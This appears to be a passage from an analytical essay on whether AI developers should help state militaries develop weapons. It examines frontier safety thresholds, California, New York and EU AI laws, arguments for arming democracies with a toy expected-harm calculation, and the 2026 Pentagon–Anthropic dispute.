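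Christensen calls weapons "a gift that keeps on giving" because the supplier can't take them back. Britain could at least have stopped further deliveries of tear gas, and the stock already delivered would eventually have been used up. A weapon design is worse in this respect because the new rulers can use it to make more weapons.

### When someone steals the design

If the developer helps the Army laboratory and a rival steals the finished design, technical safeguards would probably not help much. Galliott suggests building guns that an unauthorized user can't fire at people, and Christensen imagines weapons that their supplier could destroy remotely. Either safeguard might limit the use of a stolen weapon, but a rival with the design could leave the safeguard out of the weapons it builds.

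A developer can foresee that thieves will target weapons designs, even if it can't predict who will succeed. Forge could treat the theft as one more use that the designer could not foresee, but designers can estimate the odds without knowing each use in advance. This weakens Forge's claim that they cannot judge the effects of their work. The estimate may be very rough, but a rough estimate is enough for the expected-use view.

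It also means that a recipient's security matters as well as its intentions. A well-meaning state with careless laboratories could be a worse recipient than a less well-meaning one that keeps its secrets. Even a developer that cares only about its own country should worry about this, because a stolen weapon could be used against the people it was meant to protect. On the neutral-tool view, the thief is to blame. That is true, but most people also expect gun owners to store their guns securely.

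### Favoring a state for reasons other than nationality

The expected-use view handles both cases best, and it can still lead a developer to help one state and refuse another. If the Army laboratory's munition would probably defend a country under attack, and the Chinese institute's would probably support an invasion, the developer should prefer the Army. If the likely uses were reversed, it should prefer the institute, because the choice depends on use rather than nationality. A company that knew about the plan for Guatemala in 1954 should have refused to help the United States with it.

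A state's bad record is not always reason enough to refuse its request. *Arming the Outlaws* (Christensen 2019) considers the argument that even oppressive or aggressive states can have legitimate security interests, and that supplying them with weapons may sometimes be appropriate. A developer who took this argument seriously would have to ask what a munition was for, even when it distrusted the state making the request.

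Nationality can still be useful evidence. Knowing only that an institute belongs to the Chinese military tells a developer something about who would control the munition. But the developer may stop checking whether nationality still predicts how the weapon would be used. The Strategy Bridge's *Ethics and Arms Sales* (2016) shows how easily a buyer's alliance can be confused with its conduct. It proposes judging arms sales by just-war principles, and then recommends asking whether the buyer could be "an enduring security partner". A government can be a loyal partner of the United States for decades while using its weapons unjustly.

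## State weapons programs in capability thresholds and AI laws

A developer that judges weapons requests by their likely consequences has to know how much its model would help. Developers try to measure this in their frontier safety frameworks, and AI laws in the United States and Europe now build on these frameworks. For eleven months, Anthropic's framework treated faster weapons research by any state as a danger in itself. The company then rewrote the passage. Neither OpenAI nor Google has a similar threshold.

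Capability thresholds usually name someone a model might help, such as a novice, an expert or a team with a certain budget. This defines the level of capability to test for, not which users to refuse. If a model could help a science graduate make a nerve agent, the developer turns on safeguards for all its ordinary users, including professors of chemistry. Similarly, a threshold that names state programs commits the developer to checking whether the model is capable enough to help people who already have laboratories, money and trained staff, but not to refusing states.

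### From state programs to well-resourced teams

Anthropic added a threshold for state weapons programs in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on March 31, 2025. The threshold, CBRN-4, covered models able to "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic's examples were designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes and dramatically lowering technical barriers. A lower threshold, CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use CBRN weapons.

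"Accelerating existing processes" means speeding up weapons research, so a model could cross this threshold by helping a program that would have finished its weapon anyway. The wording did not distinguish friendly governments from hostile ones. The threshold was narrow, since it left out conventional weapons and used a middling program as its benchmark, and it called for safeguards rather than refusals. Still, it is the closest any of these companies has come to treating faster weapons research as presumptively harmful.

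Anthropic expected a model that crossed the CBRN-4 threshold to need its ASL-4 standards for deployment and security, but it left the details to a later update and replaced the whole scheme before adding them. The threshold also affected which attackers the company had to guard against. Its ASL-3 security standard excluded state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic because, the company reasoned, a model at that level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Anthropic could not have given this reason for a model that had crossed CBRN-4.

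Anthropic kept the threshold for state programs unchanged in version 2.2, in May 2025, but removed it in version 3.0, a complete rewrite published in February 2026. The new version referred to "threat actors" and gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the table of thresholds and limited the chemical and biological weapons covered to those capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) had listed the threshold for state programs among the "minor updates" of 2025, but it did not mention the removal in the entry for version 3.0.

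Anthropic revised the passage again in version 3.3, in May 2026, and kept the new wording in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. It now considers whether a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a chemical or biological agent when, with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of a small number (for example, hundreds) of world-leading specialists. A well-resourced team is one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programs. The weapon need only be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, so the new wording is stricter on this point than that of version 3.0.

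A small government program could still fit the description of a well-resourced team, but the wording no longer mentions speed. Under version 2.1, a model could meet the threshold by speeding up a program that already employed the specialists. Under version 3.4, a model meets it only if it can substitute for specialists the team lacks. The practical difference may be small, because a model that greatly accelerates the work of leading weapons scientists can probably replace one of them too. But Anthropic's current threshold would not cover a model that could only accelerate their work.

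Anthropic says the revision in version 3.3 would "better track the threat model of concern" and that it focuses on teams that are realistic for real-world threat actors. One reasonable argument for this is that a government that released a pandemic pathogen would endanger its own population and invite retaliation, whereas a terrorist group might not care. But governments have run the largest biological weapons programs in history, and such programs can kill people by accident. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people.

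### Weapons development and the balance of power

Weapons research by states also comes up in a capability threshold in the same Anthropic policy. The threshold covers AI that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". The policy's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

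Unlike the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, this one could cover missiles and drones. It also applies to any actor, since the United States could disrupt the balance of power as easily as China could. If the US military suddenly designed weapons three times as fast as anyone else, that would count as a disruption, even if one approved of it.

Anthropic gives three reasons for evaluating only AI research under this threshold for now:

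- AI research probably plays to the current strengths of AI systems.
- Progress in AI research is easier to assess than progress in the other fields.
- Automated AI research could improve AI so quickly that all the other threats would develop very quickly as well.

The last reason is the most important. If AI research is the first field to speed up, watching it gives early warning about all the others, including weapons. But the threshold for AI research is hard to meet. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles to two years' worth in one year, for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, if the effective scale of AI training normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

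Cutting a guided munition's development time from 24 months to 8 triples the pace of development. If a model did the same for weapons engineering as a whole, the field would pass the standard that Anthropic applies to AI research. Faster work on one munition doesn't mean the whole field has sped up, and Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Even so, a model might greatly help ordinary weapons engineers long before it could replace every researcher at Anthropic, in which case the early warning would come late.

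A better excuse is that the effect is hard to measure. An AI company can observe its own research every day, but to learn how much faster arms laboratories work with its model, it would need their cooperation and probably classified data. Some people have proposed ways to measure uplift in conventional weapons, but Anthropic has not adopted one in its policy. So the company has identified faster weapons development as a possible threat to international security but doesn't know how close its models are to causing it.

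If Anthropic found that a model had crossed this threshold, it plans to strengthen security, log and analyze all critical AI development, assess the model's alignment, test its safeguards harder and publish reports with outside review. None of these steps would determine which armies could use the model. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are more relevant. They call for a strong argument that the model won't make any user, even one backed by a top-tier state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally, because a company that paused alone might leave the field to less careful competitors. GovAI worries that other companies will use this change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

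The recommendation treats users the same whichever top-tier state backs them. But anyone applying it would have to decide whether a weapon held by the United States makes catastrophic harm more likely, less likely or neither, and the policy gives no method for doing so.

### Developers under a shared safety regime

One passage in Anthropic's policy does treat some actors differently. Under the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their model weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a model) against the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers that are all under such a regime could stop guarding their weights against one another.

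The reasoning is that if every leading developer had to prove to an outside body that its most capable models were safe, a developer that stole another's weights would have to keep them under the same safeguards. The theft would still be a crime, but it would not put a dangerous model in unregulated hands, so developers would not need to design their defenses for that possibility.

This exemption depends on what an actor has agreed to, not on its nationality, so a Chinese developer that joined the regime would qualify ahead of a British one that hadn't. In theory, that is a more principled distinction than one between allies and rivals. However, the exemption is part of a recommendation, and no regime of this kind exists yet. The passage also doesn't explain what would make a regime credible, or whether it would bind governments as well as companies. If a company accepted the safety rules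 but its country's military could demand its model weights, a rival would have good reason to keep treating that company as a threat.

The exemption also does not permit anyone to use a model for weapons. Two developers could trust each other not to misuse stolen weights, yet both refuse to design a munition for the other's government.

### How OpenAI, Google and Meta grade actors

OpenAI last published a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way. The company has continued to apply the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

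In April 2026, Google updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* with a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced an earlier document that defined thresholds by how much uplift a model provides toward a threat scenario. The table compares these frameworks with Anthropic's.

| Developer | Weapons covered | Actors named | Conventional weapons | Trusted customers |
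|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological only as a research category | Novices and experts; non-state actors in the description of the risk | Not covered | "Trust-based access" can serve as a safeguard |
| Google | CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Not covered | Google may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers |
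| Meta | Chemical and biological | None in its statement of scope | Not in its statement of scope | Not in its statement of scope |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological | People with basic technical training; well-resourced teams; in recommendations, users backed by top-tier states | Weapons development named but not evaluated | Trusted users can get exemptions from some filters |

Developers base all of these thresholds on people's skill and resources, not their nationality, and they worry most about people who have little of either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sorts models into three CBRN tiers. The lowest tier is for models that provide "minor uplift" to experts. The middle tier is for models that let novices create known biological or chemical threats. The top tier is for models that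 can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process without a person.

Focusing first on weak actors makes sense if the aim is to prevent terrorism. Google expects that actors with low to medium resources would probably get the most CBRN uplift. With a model's help, a small group might become able to make a weapon, while a national laboratory has its own experts and gains less from advice on basic chemistry.

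For OpenAI to track a danger, the harm must be "net new", among other criteria. This means that nobody could cause it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with the tools of 2021. The list does not include time, so the outcome is not obviously new if a model only speeds up an army's work on a weapon it could already build. The criterion is the same for every country, but less of an army's further progress counts the more capable it already is. This benefits both the United States and China, but not a poor country with few weapons scientists.

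OpenAI mentions acceleration only in its research category for nuclear and radiological weapons, which includes the ability to "significantly accelerate the development of or access to a nuclear threat while remaining undetected". Research categories have no thresholds, and the words "while remaining undetected" suggest a secret program rather than an acknowledged nuclear power improving its warheads. If OpenAI found that a model had this ability, it would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. The company explains, correctly, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and an American company can hardly consult anyone else about American secrets. But OpenAI would then be taking advice on nuclear acceleration from a government that has its own nuclear weapons program.

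### Exemptions for trusted customers

A user's identity matters when developers decide who may use a model that has crossed a threshold. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy required the company to set criteria for giving "trusted users" a model with reduced safeguards, and to show that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logs, provided equivalent assurance. Anthropic had written in its log in 2024 that it would assess potential partners on "their overall trustworthiness and the beneficial nature of their use-case". Version 3.4 still includes exemptions for trusted users from Anthropic's filters.

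There are good reasons for such exemptions. A scientist developing a vaccine may need to ask about the same pathogen as a terrorist, and a developer that refused both would impede the defense against biological weapons. Vetting is also meant to catch customers who lie about who they are, and it works well for that purpose.

Verifying a customer's identity helps much less when the customer is honest about who it is and openly wants a weapon. OpenAI requires trust-based access to rule out severe risks only "under our threat model". Its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry describes the risk as terrorism by non-state actors. A government's own program falls outside that description, so a defense ministry could meet the condition almost by definition. OpenAI would probably refuse to help any ministry make biological weapons, for legal and moral reasons, but the framework's description of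 the risk gives no reason to refuse.

Google says that small and private deployments "may pose substantially less risk" than large or public ones. This is usually right, because a larger group of users usually includes more people who would misuse the model. But a contract with an army is a highly private deployment to a single customer, and an army can do more damage than millions of members of the public.

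None of the published criteria requires a trusted customer to be American or from an allied country, so that is left to the company's judgment. A developer could therefore truthfully describe its thresholds as neutral and still give the US Army access that it would never give the Chinese army. The thresholds would not show this difference, and the developer's reasons for it would have to come from outside them.

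### What the laws leave out

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

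The act excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", among other risks, from its definition of catastrophic risk. This is probably because a US state has little power to regulate how the federal government carries out its lawful functions, rather than because the act treats lawful federal activity as incapable of causing a catastrophe. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

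Even so, it matters that California put the exclusion for lawful federal programs in its definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators could instead have exempted federal agencies from the act, acknowledging the risk and leaving it for someone else to address. Under the act as written, a developer can omit a lawful federal weapons program from its published assessment and still correctly report that it has covered every catastrophic risk the act defines. OpenAI uses the statutory term in this way when it says that the "systemic" risks in its framework include catastrophic risks under the California act.

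The exclusion is narrower in practice than it sounds. A federal program to make biological or chemical weapons would not be lawful activity, because the United States has joined the treaties that ban them and its criminal law prohibits them. The main exception is nuclear weapons, which the federal government lawfully designs and maintains.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's. Both states' laws cover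 the same weapons as the companies' policies and omit conventional weapons, regardless of who makes them.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a broader exclusion. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies, and its wording doesn't distinguish European forces from others. The act still applies to any civilian use of a military system, and a developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public must still meet the act's requirements for such models.

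According to the act's preamble, the exclusion exists because national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU's treaties, and because public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. European legislators thus assigned the danger to another body of law, and the exclusion does not imply that they considered the systems harmless.

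The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention excludes matters of national defense, which the Council's founding statute of 1949 had already put outside the organization's work. A country also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it will still respect international law and its own democratic institutions.

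An exclusion based on jurisdiction shows who has the authority to deal with a danger, but not whether the danger is real. The exclusions would cover reckless and careful armies alike, so a company that cited these laws as evidence that military customers are safe would be misreading them.

International law may not address the risks of developing weapons faster. It requires many states to review whether a new weapon is legal before they use it, but a munition could pass that review whether it took 24 months to develop or 8. Reviewers look at what the weapon does, and have no reason to consider whether its early arrival would frighten a neighboring state or make a government more willing to go to war.

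### Changing the munition's warhead

The guided munition with an ordinary explosive warhead falls outside both California's definition of catastrophic risk and the thresholds that the companies currently test for, whether the request comes from the US Army laboratory, the Gulf ministry, the Chinese institute or the armed group. It falls outside the California act because the explosive is conventional and people are supervising the work, not because the possible harm is too small, since a single strike on a crowded building could kill more than 50 people. The exclusion for federal activity therefore makes no difference to the Army's request.

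When an American developer refuses to help the Chinese institute but helps the Army, it is therefore relying on its usage policy, its contracts and export law rather than on a safety threshold. It needs a separate argument for treating the two differently.

If the warhead carried a nerve agent, a model that could guide novices through making the agent would cross OpenAI's "High" threshold, and probably Google's and Anthropic's if the expected harm were great enough. Safeguards would then apply to all four requesters by default. The developer could in principle exempt a trusted government, but nearly every country, including the United States and China, has joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. The treaty would give the developer a neutral reason to refuse everyone, so it would not have to decide which governments to trust.

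Google's thresholds cover nuclear weapons, but only in terms of the help a model could give actors with low to medium resources. Anthropic's current table no longer includes nuclear weapons, although its threshold for automated research could still cover them if the company evaluated weapons development. Under California's act, expert-level help with a nuclear weapon can be a catastrophic risk, unless the weapon is part of a lawful federal program. The exception does not extend to American allies, so the risk from helping Britain's nuclear laboratory would count under the act, as would the risk from giving the same help to China's.

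## The argument for helping democratic militaries

American AI companies mostly justify helping their own country's army and refusing China's by appealing to democracy. None of them sets out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their leaders' writings and put as strongly as possible, it has five premises:

1. Authoritarian rivals will get military AI whatever American developers do.
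2. Democratic governments are more accountable users of it, because voters, courts, legislatures and the press can restrain them.
3. If democracies go without it while their rivals have it, power will shift to authoritarian states.
4. A developer can help a democratic military without the help reaching its rivals.
5. Elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself.

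A developer that accepts all five claims will conclude that it may help the US Army laboratory with its guided munition, and perhaps that it should. It will refuse to help the Chinese institute, because China's government is the kind of rival described as a threat in the argument.

### Anthropic's coalition of democracies

Amodei has developed the argument furthest. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy by itself. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries found it better to stop competing. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that the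 strategy is fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests.

In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, still wanted to arm democracies ("I simply don't think there is any other way"). He argued that a democracy would have no good defense against AI weapons without comparably powerful AI. He also expected AI research to make one country's drones far superior to everyone else's and faster to manufacture. But he worried more than before about the democracies themselves, comparing them to an immune system, which fights disease but can also attack the body. He wanted them to defend themselves with AI in any way that did not make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". That rule forbids mass surveillance of citizens. It would probably allow the Army's munition, since a better munition does not make a country more repressive.

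Amodei gave the same reason a month later in his public statement during the dispute with the Pentagon, writing of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". The word "other" places the United States among the democracies and suggests that Anthropic helps it because it is a democracy.

The argument for helping democratic militaries depends heavily on a forecast of how much power would shift if they went without AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagined a country whose AI amounted to 100 million geniuses and which assigned 10 million of them to weapons research. Its army, facing that of a country three years behind in AI, might be like US Marines from the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen. If AI turns out to speed up weapons development only modestly, a democracy would lose little by going without it.

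There is firmer evidence that rivals are adopting military AI without American help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that China's military is buying Chinese commercial models and has used DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Most of the paper, however, argues that democracies should lead in building and adopting AI, and a country could have the best models in the world while keeping them out of its weapons laboratories. To justify helping militaries, Anthropic also needs Amodei's claim that democracies must turn their lead in AI into military strength.

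Anthropic holds that China will get military AI anyway, but it campaigns to keep chips out of China because it hopes to delay this. Amodei thinks that denying China chips can slow it by a few years at most, and Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. The two positions are consistent only if "anyway" means "sooner or later", and much of the argument concerns what democracies would do with the time in between.

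### OpenAI, Google and Palantir

In its July 2026 principles, OpenAI gives three reasons for working with the United States. The first is that the company is based there and is bound by and accountable under its laws, which OpenAI says gives it "a practical and civic reason" to engage with American institutions. The second is democracy, since the United States and many of its allies have been the main counterweight to authoritarian power. The third is that giving key allies AI can help keep the balance of power favorable to democracies. OpenAI also says its duty is to all of humanity, so its interests are broader than any one government's.

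These reasons are consistent as long as the American government is a good representative of democracy. In *OpenAI for Countries*, a paper about security in its foreign partnerships, OpenAI states that working closely with that government "best advances democratic AI". The company also argues that it can confine its help, promising that nobody will get access to its models without its direct approval and describing monitoring, encryption and protections built into the hardware. Those measures protect the model but not a weapon design that a customer has already made with it.

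Google gave the shortest version of this argument in its February 2025 post, which said that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The post named no rival and did not mention armies. The criterion is shared values, so an elected government could qualify without being an American ally.

Palantir's leaders argue mainly from patriotism. Its chief executive, Alex Karp (2023), wrote in *Our Oppenheimer Moment* that America's adversaries would not stop to debate the merits of military AI: "They will proceed." He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that the power to hurt is bargaining power, and concluded that free societies need weapons as well as moral appeal. In April 2026, Karp and a colleague, Nicholas Zamiska, went further in *The Technological Republic, in brief*, writing that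 Silicon Valley is morally indebted to the United States for its success and that its engineers have an "affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation".

Karp and Zamiska also credit American military supremacy with helping to guard nearly a century of peace between great powers. That overstates the peace, since the Second World War ended 81 years ago and American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea soon afterward. The effect of American supremacy is also hard to separate from that of nuclear weapons on both sides. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, thinks the peace is now in danger because the United States has "lost deterrence" (Semafor, *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’*, 2026). Palantir sells software for choosing targets, so its leaders profit if people believe them. The other developers also have military contracts to win, but these financial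 interests don't make the argument wrong.

The companies' reasons would support different decisions if circumstances changed. If American elections stopped being free, Amodei's main reason for helping the Army would disappear and OpenAI's would become much weaker, but the debt Karp says engineers owe the country would presumably remain. If a democracy with no American alliance asked for the munition, it could be a candidate for Amodei's coalition, but Karp's argument would give Palantir no reason to help it.

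The Gulf ministry presents the opposite problem because its state is an American partner but not a democracy. Amodei would eventually let less naturally aligned countries into his coalition if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. The ministry would easily pass a test based only on alliance, but OpenAI would weigh its record as well.

### Who decides on defense

The premise that elected governments should decide on defense concerns who has the authority to decide, so it would hold even if companies were better than governments at predicting wars. OpenAI's principles assign decisions about government AI to accountable democratic institutions rather than to unaccountable regimes or "a small group of private actors". When it announced them, OpenAI said companies' role was "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone". In his February statement, Amodei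 accepted that the Department of War makes military decisions.

Yet Amodei refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI has red lines of its own. These limits can be consistent with a government's right to decide how the country defends itself, because that right does not include a right to everything private companies could sell it, unless a law grants one. Amodei acknowledged that the Department has a choice too, writing that it was its "prerogative" to choose contractors closer to its vision (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The premise is therefore a good reason for a supplier not to interfere in particular operations, but a poor reason to think that a company must become a supplier.

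Karp thinks the government would not accept a refusal for long. Fortune (2026) reports that he warned a technology conference in March that companies that took away white-collar jobs and also let down the military would see their technology nationalized. He may be right, and if so, companies would be prudent to cooperate, but that would not show that the government was entitled to their help.

### Permission, duty or lesser harm

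The companies' conclusions differ in strength. Google allows itself to take on a project if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. OpenAI says it expects to work with the United States and its allies, but it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership. Karp and Zamiska consider helping a duty: "If a U.S. Marine asks for a better rifle, we should build it". They accept continued debate about where the country should send the Marine, but not about whether to equip him.

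The five premises might show that the United States as a whole needs military AI, but they do not show that any particular company has a duty to provide it. The moral debt that engineers are said to owe their country is meant to establish that duty. Even if they owe such a debt, it is unclear why they must repay it by designing weapons rather than by, say, paying taxes. The debt also has little to do with democracy, since people can owe a great deal to a country whose government they never elected.

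The argument is most convincing as a claim that helping democratic militaries is the lesser harm. It requires only that democratic governments be more accountable than authoritarian ones, and they could still misuse the help they get. Even if the Army might someday use the munition unjustly, a developer could reasonably believe that a world in which only China had such munitions would be worse. Amodei's comparison with the immune system fits this reading.

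The argument treats helping with weapons as a lesser harm, so it justifies only help that prevents a greater one. It covers speeding up a munition that would help deter an invasion of Taiwan, but not speeding up the same munition for use against a weak country that threatens nobody, even though the same Army laboratory is asking. It also doesn't obviously justify military superiority. Democracies only need to keep up with authoritarian states to prevent power from shifting to them, whereas Amodei wants democracies to "match and outclass them militarily". The extra strength needs its own justification, because it may alarm rivals and lead them to arm faster.

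### The argument as a sum

Whether helping is the lesser harm depends on how large the various effects are. One can write them as a sum:

Net effect = *p* × (*D* − *M* − *R* − *L*)

- *D* is the gain in deterrence, meaning the harm that the help prevents by discouraging or defeating attacks.
- *M* is the harm that the recipient does by misusing the help.
- *R* is the harm that results from the rival's response, for instance if it builds more weapons or strikes early.
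- *L* is the harm from leakage, when the model or the design reaches somebody else.
- *p* is the chance that no other supplier would have stepped in.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer helps the Army laboratory finish its munition in 8 months instead of 24. Over the life of the design, having the munition sooner prevents an expected 100 deaths by deterring attacks (*D*). Misuse by the United States causes an expected 10 deaths (*M*), the rival's response causes 40 (*R*), and leaks cause 15 (*L*). If nobody else would have helped, *p* is 1 and the developer prevents 100 − 65 = 35 expected deaths on balance.

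If there is an 80 percent chance that another company would have given the same help, then *p* is 0.2, and the benefit and the harm attributable to the developer shrink by the same proportion. The deaths it can take credit for preventing fall from 100 to 20, and the deaths it has to answer for fall from 65 to 13, so its decision prevents only 7 deaths on balance.

The chance of a substitute also can't turn a net harm into a net benefit. If the rival's response caused 80 deaths instead of 40, helping would lead to a net loss of 5 lives with no substitute and 1 life with the 80 percent chance of one. Helping would still be the wrong choice, but the choice would matter less.

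Nobody has real figures for these terms, and a small error in a large one can reverse the result, but the sum can still show what a developer has left unsaid. The premises about rivals and the balance of power suggest that *D* is large, the one about accountability suggests that *M* is small, and the one about confinement suggests that *L* is small. None of the five premises concerns *R*. Amodei expects that a strong enough coalition would persuade its adversaries to stop competing, which could make *R* negative, but that is a hope about how they would react. The premise about elected governments does not correspond to any term in the sum. It concerns who should estimate the terms, and a government with intelligence agencies may well estimate *D* and *R* better than a software company can.

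### When another supplier is ready

For a single American company, *p* is probably well below 1. After Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract, Palantir took on the work. Substitutes were available even sooner when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that xAI had already signed a deal for the Department's classified systems, and that OpenAI announced its own within hours of Anthropic's latest refusal. These cases show that other suppliers were willing, but not that they were equally good. Neither case was specifically about designing weapons, and a somewhat weaker model might save the Army laboratory fewer months in that work.

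If every capable American developer refused, *p* would be close to 1, unless the government built its own model or took one over. The claim that withholding AI shifts power to authoritarian states is therefore much more plausible for the whole industry than for one company. Amodei has written of AI development in general that if one company doesn't build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". A company that believes the same about military customers can't also say that its own refusal would shift the balance of power toward China. It also can't excuse its help by saying a competitor would have stepped in, and then take full credit for the deterrence.

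In its principles, Google says it will consider whether a project needs custom research or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology". Refusing a project has less effect when the technology is widely available, but Google doesn't explain whether wide availability counts for or against taking a project on.

A company might argue that it should be the supplier because it would take more care than others. OpenAI makes this argument about its contract with the Department of War. It says that other laboratories have reduced or removed their technical guardrails and rely mainly on usage policies, while its own layers of safeguards protect better against unacceptable use. Unlike the argument that somebody else would do the work anyway, this one rests on an improvement that the company's involvement would bring.

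Suppose, in the invented example, that the substitute's laxer safeguards would raise the deaths from misuse from 10 to 30. Its help would then prevent 15 deaths on balance, while the careful company's would prevent 35. With an 80 percent chance of the substitute stepping in, the careful company's decision to help would prevent an expected 35 − (0.8 × 15) = 23 deaths, compared with 7 when the two suppliers were equally careful.

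This argument is serious for operational uses such as choosing targets, because the supplier can watch what the army does with the model and block some of it. It is much weaker for weapons research, because the supplier has no control over where the army fires the finished munition ten years later. The harm from misuse would then be about the same whichever company had helped, and the value of the careful company's involvement would fall back toward 7.

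The same reasoning applies to refusing the Chinese institute. The developers say that rivals will get military AI anyway, so a refusal may prevent little harm. Amodei faced a similar objection when he argued against selling chips to China. He accepted that China would develop its own chip industry "one way or another", but expected this to take many years, during which American chips would give China a big boost. A refusal can be worthwhile even if it only delays the outcome. If a Chinese model would save the institute 12 of the 16 months, an American refusal would still delay the munition by four months.

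## Whether democratic governments are accountable users

The argument for arming democracies assumes that voters, courts, legislatures and the press can stop an elected government from misusing military AI. They can do so only if someone outside the military learns of the misuse and has the power to end it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of this assumption, because the company sued and the government had to produce internal emails and memoranda.

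### The demand for all lawful use

Before the dispute, the US military used Claude under a usage policy looser than the public one. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were in place when the Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company up to $200 million.

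In the fall of 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. Amodei objected to mass surveillance of Americans on principle, because he thought the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble them into a profile of almost anyone. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, because he thought current models were too unreliable. He thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defense, and he offered to help the Department with research to make them more reliable. Anthropic might therefore drop this limit once models were reliable enough.

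Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on February 26 and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

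On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He then made formal designations under two laws. Anthropic received its notice on March 4. The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, emailed it about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

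### OpenAI's contract and its amendment

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on February 27 and published the main clauses the next day. It said it had asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

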